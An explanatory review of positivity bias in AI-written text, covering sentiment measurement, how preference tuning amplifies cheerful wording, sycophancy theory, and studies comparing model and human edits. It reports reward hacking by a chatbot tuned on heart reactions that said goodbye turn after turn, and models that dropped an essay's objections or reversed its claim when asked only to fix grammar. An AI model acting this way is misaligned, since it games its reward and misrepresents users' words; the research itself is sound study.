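# Positive emotional bias in AI-written web text and its effect on later training data

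## What emotional tone is, and how web text becomes training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to predict how a passage continues by training on large amounts of text. People now use them to write or edit a substantial part of what appears on the web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 303 US adults whether online writing feels "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful" as AI content spreads, and 72% leaned towards yes. Developers train new models largely on web text, so the tone of one generation's writing could pass into the next.

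The owner of a restaurant that is about to close might write, "The restaurant closes for good on Friday 12 June. The rent went up." A chatbot asked for something warmer might write, "It has been a great eleven years! Join us on Friday 12 June for one last dinner as we close this chapter." Both notices give the date, but the second sounds happier and leaves out the rent increase.

The two notices differ in sentiment, which is how positive, neutral or negative a text sounds, as scored by a word list or a trained classifier. A positivity bias is a systematic tendency to write more positively than some stated comparison text, such as human writing on the same subject. A thousand notices from a model, each more cheerful than the one an owner wrote about the same closure, would be evidence of this bias, but a single cheerful notice would not.

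### Three ways to score a text

The simplest way to measure emotional tone is with a word list. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, links English words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive and negative sentiment. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the density of words in each category in essays before and after editing. Anyone can check such a count by hand, but it doesn't account for context. When Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) applied a word-based measure to *Moby Dick* in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, they had to exclude "Coffin", a common surname on Nantucket. A plain count also gives weak and strong words the same weight. Under LIWC, an older list, a restaurant with "okay" food scores as well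 as one with "exceptional" food.

That last complaint comes from Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, who built a rule-based scorer to fix it. Ten people rated each candidate word from −4 to +4, and the average became the word's score: 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great", −2.5 for "horrible". Rules then adjust the scores for exclamation marks, capitals, intensifiers such as "extremely", negation and the word "but". In the widely used Python version, Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, turn the total *s* into a final score between −1 and 1 with the formula

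*s* / √(*s*² + 15).

By the usual convention a text counts as positive from 0.05 upwards and as negative from −0.05 downwards.

The method works well on the sentence "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", which most readers would call a complaint. The "but" rule halves the scores before "but" (3.1 for "great" becomes 1.55) and multiplies those after it by 1.5 (−2.5 for "horrible" becomes −3.75). The total is −2.2, and the final score is −2.2 / √19.84, or about −0.49.

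The first sentence of the owner's flat notice contains one rated word, the "good" in "closes for good". The total is 1.9 and the final score is 0.44, so an announcement of failure counts as clearly positive. "Good morning" at the head of an eviction letter gets the same 0.44. The chatbot's opening, "It has been a great eleven years!", gets 3.1 for "great" and 0.292 for the exclamation mark, for a final score of 0.66. The arithmetic doesn't separate pleasure from courtesy or salesmanship. It can also miss negation. Hutto and Gilbert illustrate their negation rule with "The food here isn't really all that great", but the Python code checks only the three words before "great", and "isn't" is four words back. The code finds no negation, treats "really" as an intensifier, and scores this lukewarm sentence 0.66 too.

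A trained classifier does not use the list. Its makers take a model that has already learned general patterns of language, often RoBERTa, and train it further on labelled examples until its output matches the labels. Dolezal and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets. They gave it the first 500 characters of each web document, and it returned probabilities that the text was negative, neutral or positive. They then counted the document under the most probable label. A page rated 40% positive, 35% neutral and 25% negative therefore counts the same as one rated 98% positive, and any bad news after the first 500 characters is not measured.

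Classifiers handle context better than lists do, but they may misread text that differs from their training examples. *Disaster Emotion* applied a RoBERTa model trained on tweets to news articles and, because of this mismatch, had two people label 50 items by hand as a check. People also disagree about tone, which limits how accurate any measure of it can appear. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, found that their classifier matched human labels of positive or negative on 75% of headlines, while human raters agreed with each other on 80%. For named emotions such as anger and fear, the two figures fell to 39% and 36%. Findings about "more joy" or "less fear" therefore deserve much less trust than findings about positive versus negative tone.

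Two sentiment tools can also agree on a trend but disagree on the level, so a score of 0.2 on one has no fixed equivalent on another. Muteba Mwamba and Mago (2026), in *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis*, scored 6,757 headlines with VADER and with a classifier. The monthly averages rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.81), but the classifier gave the lower score in 57 of 58 months. The two tools were not independent, because the classifier was trained on VADER's labels.

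Rozado and colleagues argue that individual errors matter little in an average over millions of headlines. That holds when the errors are random, but they may not be in a comparison of human and AI-written text. Models tend to use polished, courteous phrasing, and a tool that scores such phrasing as positive will consistently rate their text too high. Part of any measured gap may therefore reflect politeness rather than positive emotion.

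### How positive is ordinary writing?

Normal human writing leans positive, so zero on a sentiment scale is a poor baseline for it. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the "Pollyanna Hypothesis", that human communication everywhere leans positive, based on several small cross-cultural studies. Dodds and colleagues tested the idea on the most frequent words from 24 collections of text in 10 languages, including books, news, social media, song lyrics and web pages. They paid native speakers to rate each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral, and gathered 50 ratings per word, about five million in all. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above 5. Rare words leaned positive nearly as much as common ones. *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011) had found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 English words.

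These are ratings of single words out of context, and Dodds and colleagues note that many texts will not skew positive. News is a clear example. Rozado and colleagues scored 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States and found that they grew steadily more negative between 2000 and 2019. The share of headlines expressing anger roughly doubled, the share expressing fear rose by 150%, and emotionally neutral headlines became 30% less common. The sentiment trend held when they kept only the 18 outlets with continuous coverage, so new outlets joining the sample did not cause it.

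Whether a model's writing is too positive depends on the text it is compared with. A model could write more cheerfully than a 2019 headline and less cheerfully than a typical holiday advertisement. The best comparison is human writing in the same genre, on the same facts, scored with the same tool. This is especially important in web studies, because if people mostly use chatbots for product descriptions and company blogs, AI-written pages will score high partly because those kinds of pages have always been positive.

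### Some things a cheerful tone is not

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the restaurant owner tells a chatbot that the business is doomed, and the chatbot agrees although the accounts look healthy, its reply is both sycophantic and gloomy. The upbeat closure notice is cheerful without flattering anyone's opinion. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the more positive sentiment of AI-written pages to the "sycophantic and overoptimistic nature" of current models, but they measured the tone of web pages, where there is no user to agree with. Sycophancy and cheerfulness may share a cause, but their data cannot show that.

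Flattening is a drift toward neutral sentiment that weakens both praise and complaint. If a model rewrites a furious review and a rapturous one and both come back mild, the average sentiment may not change, so a study that reports only averages can miss the flattening. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, gives some reason to expect flattening. It reports that studies of sentiment consistently find AI text more neutral than human text, but disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. More than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, so the result may not apply to current systems.

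Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives each of a hundred struggling restaurants a 90% chance of surviving the year and sixty survive, it is badly calibrated, even if its prose is dry. Warmly worded text can also give well-calibrated probabilities. Whether training on cheerful text also raises the probabilities a model gives to good outcomes is an empirical question that can't be answered by measuring sentiment alone.

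### How a model is made, and where tone gets in

Developers start with a crawl, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. The crawl already has a tone, since much of the web exists to sell things. Developers then filter out duplicates, spam and abusive pages, and often keep text that resembles a chosen sample of good writing. These filters can shift sentiment in either direction. Removing pages with obscenities also removes some angry writing, and preferring encyclopedia-like prose favours a neutral tone. The remaining text, together with books, code and other sources, forms the training corpus from which the model learns.

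Training a model only to predict the text in that corpus produces a base model. A base model can continue an angry rant as readily as a wedding toast, but it may still lean positive. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, from −50 to +50. People rate equal gains and losses about equally strongly in this task, but most of the models rated gains more strongly, as did the one base model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B. Its fitted ratings for £5 averaged +41 for a win and −32 for a loss. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, and the asymmetry largely faded when the two later models they retested could compare outcomes side by side. Numerical ratings are also only indirect evidence about prose style. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all of a model's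 cheerfulness comes from later training.

The later stage is preference tuning, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If raters even slightly prefer the warmer of two equally useful answers, the reward model can learn that preference and tuning can amplify it. Users of the finished product also affect tone, because many ask for a friendlier version.

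### The four-link chain

The concern about later training data depends on four claims: models write upbeat text, that text accumulates online, it enters a training corpus, and successor models learn its tone. Successor models are later models whose training corpus contains text written by earlier ones. When their output is also published online, the process repeats, forming a retraining loop. Any one of the four claims could be false even if the other three are true.

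The first fails if the cheerfulness comes from the genre or the request, or if flattening is the stronger effect. The second can fail even when AI-written text is everywhere, because the average tone of the web stays the same if cheerful AI marketing has merely replaced cheerful human marketing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one crawlable page in four contains AI-written text as of August 2026. The term here covers both text that a model generated and text that it substantially edited, which may differ in tone. Such estimates depend on AI detectors, classifiers that mistake some human text for AI text and some AI text for human text. Before correction, the study's detector flagged a substantial share of pages from before commercial language models existed.

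The third link depends on what developers keep. As a rough illustration, suppose a quarter of a corpus is AI-written, and that quarter is more positive by some amount *d* than the human text it displaced. The corpus average then rises by *d*/4. A filter that removes half of the AI-written pages and none of the human ones would cut the AI-written share to a seventh, which reduces the rise to *d*/7 but doesn't eliminate it.

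As for the fourth, a successor could learn that company blogs are cheerful and write cheerfully only when asked for a company blog. Later preference tuning may also overwrite what the model learned from the corpus. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI-written web text to affect base training but probably not the later stages, which mostly use newly generated data. That is plausible, though the model generating that data may have the same cheerful bias. Model collapse, the best-known danger of retraining, is a separate problem in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and then quality. A corpus could grow steadily more cheerful without any collapse, and collapse could remove the rare extremes of both joy and anger, which would look more like a flattening of tone.

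## Preference data and reward models: does tuning favour upbeat answers?

Suppose that before preference tuning, the restaurant owner's chatbot would write an upbeat closure notice 40% of the time. Raters compare pairs of drafts and choose the upbeat one in 55 cases out of 100. Tuning on this slight preference can produce a model that writes the upbeat notice 83% of the time.

### How tuning enlarges a small preference

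The usual tuning objective has two parts. One pays the model for answers that the reward model scores highly. The other charges it for moving away from where it started, because a model that chases reward alone soon writes incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective in an early demonstration at OpenAI. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise on average is

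*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ).

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the tuned model, respectively, give that answer. Researchers call a model's full set of answer probabilities its policy. The logarithm, averaged over the tuned model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the starting one. A larger coefficient β penalises that movement more heavily.

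A little calculus gives the ideal solution. At the maximum, with the probabilities still summing to one, log(π/π₀) must equal *r*/β plus a constant. Therefore

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

*Z* cancels when two kinds of answer are compared. If upbeat drafts receive 0.2 more reward than plain ones and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of an upbeat draft by exp(0.2/0.1) = *e*², or about 7.4. An upbeat share of 40% before tuning (odds of 0.67 to 1) would become 83% (odds of 4.9 to 1).

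The gap of 0.2 corresponds to the 55% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models assume. It gives the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B as 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)). With β at 1, this gap would raise the upbeat share from 40% to only 45%, but with β at 0.05 it would raise it to 97%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, and developers often rescale rewards (Ziegler and colleagues set theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), so β values from different studies can't be compared directly. The formula also gives the result of perfect optimisation, which real training only approaches.

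Some developers use a simpler method, best-of-*N*, in which the model writes several drafts and the reward model picks one. If four drafts each have a 40% chance of being upbeat, at least one is upbeat 87% of the time. A reward model that always scored upbeat drafts higher would therefore make 87% of the chosen answers upbeat without changing the model that writes them.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books with positive sentiment. Labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time. After 5,000 such choices, evaluators preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time, and 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Tuning changed the output greatly even though the labels were noisy. On sentiment, the researchers and the hired labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the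 time, when chance would give 25%. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) describes a similar experiment that used a film-review classifier as the reward and raised GPT-2's average sentiment score from 0.27 to 0.80. In both cases the researchers asked for positivity, so the results show that tuning can amplify a preference for positive text but leave open whether ordinary raters have that preference.

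### The mean-gap condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning makes an unwanted habit more common. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference tuning described above.) Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the one used here; the formulas below keep the convention above. Their habit is agreement with a user's false belief. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that show the habit, *m*₁ the average of exp(*r*/β) among those answers, and *m*₀ the same average among the rest. Ideal tuning then changes the share by

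*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*.

The habit grows if *m*₁ exceeds *m*₀. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), a model that almost never or almost always shows the habit changes little unless the reward gap is very large.

When optimisation pressure is weak, the condition simplifies to the mean-gap condition, under which the habit grows if answers that show it earn a higher mean reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the raters. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they convert the raters' probability of choosing the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average these log-odds. If the reward model's assumptions fit the raters' choices, the mean gap has the same sign as this average.

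Upbeat answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than plain ones, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of upbeat closure notices are mildly warm and beat plain ones 60% of the time, while the other 10% are gushing and win 2% of the time. The warm notices score 0.41 above the plain ones and the gushing notices 3.89 below, so the average upbeat notice scores 0.02 below a plain one. Very light tuning would slightly reduce the upbeat share. But tuning at β = 0.1 with the same rewards would raise it from 40% to 97%, because it would nearly eliminate the gushing notices and multiply the odds of a warm notice relative to a plain one by about 58. The mean gap in scores is therefore a poor guide to the effect of heavy tuning, as Shapira and colleagues themselves warn.

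Much of this analysis of sycophancy also applies to tone. The formula for the change in share holds for any yes-or-no property of an answer, so "upbeat" can replace "agrees with the user". For tuning to increase the share of upbeat answers, the starting model must produce both upbeat and plain answers to the same prompt, and raters must favour the upbeat ones on average, measured in log-odds. Whether raters do so has to be tested. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement: an agreeing answer feels more supportive, and some raters share the user's mistake. Only the first reason has an obvious counterpart for tone.

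Their own measurements also concern agreement. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-*N* selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. So even for sycophancy, the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. A similar split by prompt seems likely for tone, because raters who enjoy a warm reply about holiday plans may dislike one about a bereavement.

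Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. During tuning, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that shows the habit, with

λ = β log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

when this is positive and zero otherwise. In the opening example λ comes to 0.2, exactly the reward advantage of the upbeat drafts, and the share stays at 40%. Of all the policies that don't increase the habit, this is the one closest to the ordinary tuned policy, so it gives up as little as possible of what tuning achieved. A single penalty shared by all prompts is more practical and keeps the habit from growing on average.

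The correction is harder to apply to tone. Agreement with a false belief is always a fault, but cheerfulness often suits the request, so the penalty would need a detector for unwarranted cheer. A sentiment classifier that mistakes courtesy for joy would penalise politeness, and a model trained with the penalty might learn cheerful phrasing that the classifier misses. The penalty also holds the model only to its starting level, so it would preserve any positive lean already present. Marks and Vollberg's preliminary result for one base model suggests such a lean. Shapira and colleagues leave the experimental test of their correction to later work.

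### What raters and reward models favour

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the sentiment of preferred and dispreferred answers in two public preference datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by AI models from 0 to 10. They classed answers scoring above the midpoint of the scale as preferred and those below it as dispreferred, then measured sentiment with VADER. This gave 97,108 preferred and 39,634 dispreferred answers in PRISM, and 387,224 and 124,504 in UltraFeedback. Preferred answers were more positive on average in both datasets (*p* < 0.001), and the gap was larger for the human ratings in PRISM than for the AI ratings in UltraFeedback.

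With samples this large, even a tiny gap passes a significance test, so the *p*-value is a poor measure of the gap's size. The design also mixes prompts together. A question about a birthday party may get cheerful answers with high ratings, while a question about a violent crime gets a gloomy refusal with a low rating. That would create a gap even if raters did not prefer cheerful answers when comparing responses to the same question, which is the comparison the tuning formula depends on. Length may also contribute, because VADER can score a long, mildly pleasant answer close to 1. Bian and colleagues describe the link between preference data and model behaviour as correlational.

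Votes between two answers to the same prompt are closer to the data the formula requires. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to sort the replies into five tones, with instructions to judge the manner of the reply and ignore whether the subject was happy or sad. This avoids some of the problems with word lists. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time and negative ones 78.3% of the time, while positive replies beat neutral ones 58.6% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the 58.6% rate would score positive replies about 0.35 higher than neutral ones, and tuning at β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of a positive reply by about 32.

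Length and formatting account for some of this advantage. When LMArena fitted a regression with only tone and emoji count, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042. Adding length and formatting reduced it to 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Neutral and negative tones had negative coefficients in both versions, but very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The current copy of the post on Arena's site attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for it. This evidence suggests that chat users like expressive replies, especially cheerful ones.

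These votes are observational, and better models may happen to write more cheerfully. This matters less than it may seem for predicting the effects of tuning, because the formula amplifies whatever accompanies high reward, whether or not it causes the reward. If a model's more cheerful drafts also tend to be more helpful, tuning for helpfulness will make it more cheerful. But Arena voters mostly compare different models, and a link between cheer and quality across models may not hold among the drafts of a single model.

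In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of sentiment on reward-model scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment, then rewrite that version back to the original sentiment. They compared the scores of the two rewrites, rather than comparing a rewrite with the original answer, because rewriting also fixes typos and tidies sentences. Both rewrites include such changes, so their effect cancels on average. By this measure, sentiment affected scores from several leading reward models more than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts suggested, while much of the apparent preference for long answers disappeared.

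Reber and colleagues print ten sample dialogue answers, in which the positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one eight times, tied once and scored lower once. The samples also show how hard it is to change only the tone. An answer that called bouillabaisse "a wonderful example" of a seafood soup scored 0.102, and a version that called it "a disappointing example" scored 0.051, but it is also odd to recommend a dish by calling it disappointing. In a film review that began by awarding 2 points instead of 1, "the best movie" scored slightly below "the worst movie", presumably because the praise contradicted the rating. The experiment compares positive with negative wording, whereas most closure notices, health leaflets and product pages could be either warm or plain. A reward model could score needlessly negative wording much lower and still score warm and plain wording the same.

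Reward models can also exaggerate preferences that people hold weakly or not at all. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double-rewriting method to strengthen one of five features in an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. Averaged over the five, strengthening the feature correlated slightly negatively with human approval (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's scores (+0.36). Reward models chose the more sycophantic answer about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), while general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The paper did not test cheerfulness separately, although its sample flattering answer calls exercise "truly amazing". These results make it risky to infer how strongly a reward model favours cheerfulness from how strongly raters do. The same caution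 applies to reward models' penalty for hedging, which is relevant to calibration and is discussed with the forecasting evidence.

### Tuning a chatbot for hearts

The most direct experiment on a deployed chatbot comes from Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart emoji ("Love"), and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart, then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

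In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version got 28% more. The larger gain raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.100% to 0.128%, and the confidence interval for the smaller gain only just excludes zero. A RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier rated the heart-tuned replies as more positive, and Han and colleagues saw more cheerful wording and more exclamation marks in samples, but they give no figure for the change in sentiment. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies cannot explain the more positive tone.

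Because the three versions differ only in one weight, this is causal evidence that optimising for a sign of user approval can make a chatbot more cheerful. The tuning changed more than vocabulary. When a user said the day was going badly, the baseline model sympathised and asked what was wrong. The heart-tuned model also assured the user that "tough times are temporary, and things can improve", and it offered support resources instead of asking what was wrong. Nothing in the exchange supported that prediction. Han and colleagues also found that the heart-predicting reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it did little to discourage pleasant but unsupported statements.

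The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and in some conversations the aggressive version said it turn after turn. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. The increase in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a surface feature that correlates with approval. Cheerfulness may have increased partly for the same reason.

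A heart conveys more warmth than most feedback, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues caution that relying on hearts alone would overweight a narrow dimension that mainly captures positive tone. Raters judging the accuracy of a tax explanation would give different feedback. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers reward warmth, and is at best an upper estimate of the effect of ordinary helpfulness ratings.

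### Summaries that turn neutral

Studies of summarisation find a drift towards neutral sentiment instead. For *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using only source texts with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They first trained the models on example summaries (supervised fine-tuning), then tuned them on preferences with either PPO or DPO. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm for maximising a reward model's score. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

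One study measured the variance of sentiment across summaries, which is high when some are strongly positive and others strongly negative, and low when all have a similar tone.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
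| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

Three annotators who looked at 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-tuned ones less expressive (flattening, as defined earlier). They gave these an average rating of 2.1, against 3.4 for the supervised ones.

*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports a similar drift in eight languages. Variance fell from 0.72 in the English source texts to 0.54 in the tuned models' summaries, and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian. These figures are weaker evidence about tuning because they compare summaries with full texts. Any summary that keeps the facts and drops the outbursts will be flatter than its source, whoever writes it. Machine translation of the datasets may also have dulled the emotion.

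Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the KL penalty suppresses emotional words because it pushes the model towards common, predictable wording, and words such as "devastated" are rarer than plain ones such as "sad". They split the training signal into contributions from the reward, the KL penalty and a further PPO term that limits the size of each update, and estimated how each affected the probability of emotional words. They attribute about 82% of the suppression to the KL penalty in one study and 62% in the other. They appear to have misread the 82% figure. In the table behind it, each component's positive and negative shares add up to one, so 82% is the negative share of the KL penalty's own influence, not its share of the total suppression. The negative share was also 58% for the reward model and 75% for the update limit.

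The explanation also fits poorly with the objective. The penalty depends on the ratio between the tuned and starting probabilities, not on how rare a word is. If the starting model and the tuned model both write "devastated" in 1% of summaries, the ratio is one, so its logarithm and the penalty are both zero. By itself, the penalty would preserve whatever emotional range the supervised model had. A larger β should therefore keep variance closer to 0.210, but in the table variance falls as β rises under both methods. Krasitskii and colleagues take this trend as support for their account, but it is evidence against that account under their stated objective.

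One result does support Krasitskii and colleagues. When they relaxed the penalty for emotional words only, variance recovered from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how far they relaxed it, with almost no loss on a standard measure of summary quality. The penalty evidently had some effect in these training runs, even if the theory of ideal tuning doesn't predict it. Imperfect optimisation may be responsible. The reward model may be too, as Krasitskii and colleagues concede that preference data favouring neutral summaries could contribute. The evidence for the flattening is stronger than the evidence for its cause, but it comes from two small models and one research group.

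### Can both findings hold?

A more cheerful chatbot and a flatter summariser are compatible findings, because positivity bias is a shift in average sentiment, while flattening is a reduction in its spread. Suppose half of a supervised model's summaries score −0.5 and half +0.5, giving an average of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If the complaints score −0.1 and the praise +0.4 after tuning, the variance falls by three quarters, to about 0.06, and the average rises to 0.15. A model that softens complaints more than praise would therefore produce both findings. Neither study by Krasitskii and colleagues reports whether the average went up or down, so it is unknown whether the summarisers did this.

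Raters also have reason to treat warmth differently in summaries and chat replies. A summary should report someone else's feelings, so a rater checking it against the source has reason to mark down added warmth. A chat reply is addressed to the rater or the user, who may enjoy the warmth. Tuning amplifies whichever wording earns more reward, whether cheerful or plain. Arena's voters marked neutral replies down, so a model tuned on their votes should become more expressive. A reward model trained on judgements of summaries could push the same starting model towards neutral prose.

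The baselines also differ. Han and colleagues compared a heart-tuned chatbot with one that developers had already tuned for helpfulness and safety, while Krasitskii and colleagues compared preference-tuned summarisers with supervised ones. Neither comparison includes a base model, so neither measures the whole change from web text to finished assistant. If the example answers used in the supervised stage are cheerful, that stage could also make models more upbeat, and both designs would miss it. Experiments with rewriting chains, described in a later section, do compare base models with tuned ones, though on a different task.

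A more decisive test would take one open model with a released checkpoint from every training stage and give each checkpoint the same mix of good news, bad news and plain requests for information. It would report the average and spread of sentiment for each kind of prompt. In the evidence so far, users favour warm answers in chat votes and reactions, and tuning can strongly amplify that preference. No one has measured how much of a typical assistant's cheerfulness comes from tuning on such preferences.

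## Controlled comparisons: model text beside human text on the same task

Researchers have compared model and human writing on the same task to find out whether models write more positively than people, with mixed results. Models added both positive and negative words to student essays, gave film plots happier endings, and answered angry posts about climate change in a neutral tone.

### Editing what someone else wrote

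In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote short opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to three models: gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a version of Claude Haiku. This let them compare each model's changes to a draft with the student's own changes.

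The students' revisions typically changed the density of words in each category of the NRC Emotion Lexicon by less than 5%. The models raised the density of positive words by 37–54% and of trust-related words by 17–53%, but also raised that of negative words by 24–38%. The paper's introduction describes a rough doubling of both positive and negative sentiment, which overstates these figures. The changes were larger when the models worked without the expert's comments.

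Part of this increase may be a side effect of tighter prose. Density is the number of emotional words divided by the total number of words, so it rises when other words are removed. The models' general edits cut the share of pronouns by 40–60% and of determiners such as "the" by 25–50%. If an editor removes 20 such words from a 100-word passage with six positive words, the density of positive words rises from 6% to 7.5%, a 25% increase. But removing these words raises the densities of positive and negative words by the same proportion, so it can't explain why positive words increased more.

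Two of the edits played down bad news. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars: they do not eliminate accidents, the technology takes time to learn, other industries would lose money, and the car cannot decide what to do in some situations. The student still supported the cars. In its general edit, gpt-5-mini kept the benefits and the conclusion but replaced all four objections with a one-clause concession that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. The draft also mentioned the death of an Arizona woman, which became "the fatal Arizona collision".

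Another student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the claim, so it no longer supports the student's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations and did not count how often drawbacks disappeared.

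They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Among people who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the group without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Taking no side also differs from having a neutral tone, since an essay can be warm about both sides.

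Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, reached a different result with some of the same material. Their English texts were the 86 self-driving-car essays in three successive versions, 402 other student essays, and 89 very short arguments. They gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 three examples of good revisions and asked it to improve each text. Average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found no positivity bias and concluded that the model tends to make arguments more neutral.

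They also sorted the rewrites by how far each score moved relative to the original. A rise of more than 20% counted as a positive shift, a fall of more than 20% as a negative one, and anything between as neutral. They report 335 negative, 203 neutral and 211 positive shifts, which add up to the 749 English texts and give shares of 44.7%, 27.1% and 28.2%. The paper prints 46.16%, 26.40% and 27.44%, which fit 355 negative shifts out of 769, so one of the figures probably contains a typing error. Negative shifts are the largest group either way.

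The category names are easy to misread. A text that goes from 0.10 to 0.07 counts as a "negative shift" although it is still positive, and a "neutral shift" means only that the score barely moved. Relative change also becomes meaningless near zero, because a text that rises from 0.001 to 0.101 has gained 10,000%. Such cases explain how the average shift could be +629% when the median was −15%. The small fall in average sentiment is more useful, but it did not hold in German, where rewriting made the short arguments much more positive.

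The same essays became more positive in one experiment and less positive in another. The models and prompts differed, but the choice of score also matters. Suppose a 100-word passage contains six positive and three negative words, and a model raises these counts by 45% and 31%, roughly the middle of the ranges that Abdulhai and colleagues found. Positive words minus negative words then rises from 3 to about 4.8 per hundred words, an increase of 60%. A score that averages over the emotional words alone rises only from 0.33 to 0.38. This second score changes little even when emotional language increases a lot, provided that positive and negative words increase together. It would still not fall, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the models or prompts.

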